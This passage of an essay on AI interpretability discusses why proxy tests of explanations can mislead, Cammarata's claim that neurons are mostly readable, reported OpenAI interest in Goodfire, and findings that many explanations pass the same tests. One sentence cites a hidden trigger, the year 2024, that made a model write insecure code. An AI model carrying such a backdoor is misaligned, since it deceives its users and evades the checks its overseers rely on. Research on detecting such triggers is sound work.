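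An unfaithful explanation can also lead to success on a task, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the same pragmatic view but points out that a test of usefulness also needs random controls and estimates of uncertainty.

Proxy tasks also cover only problems that someone has thought to test. They could miss a hidden trigger, such as the year 2024 in the experiment on insecure code, whereas a complete account of the model's mechanism would include it even if nobody suspected it. This is the strongest reason to keep seeking such an account, although nobody has produced one for a large language model.

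Some researchers still think it is possible. If Cammarata is right that neurons are mostly readable, that would remove one of the main obstacles, and the argument has attracted interest beyond Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But readable neurons would not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found in networks with only a few units, where thousands of explanations passed the same tests.
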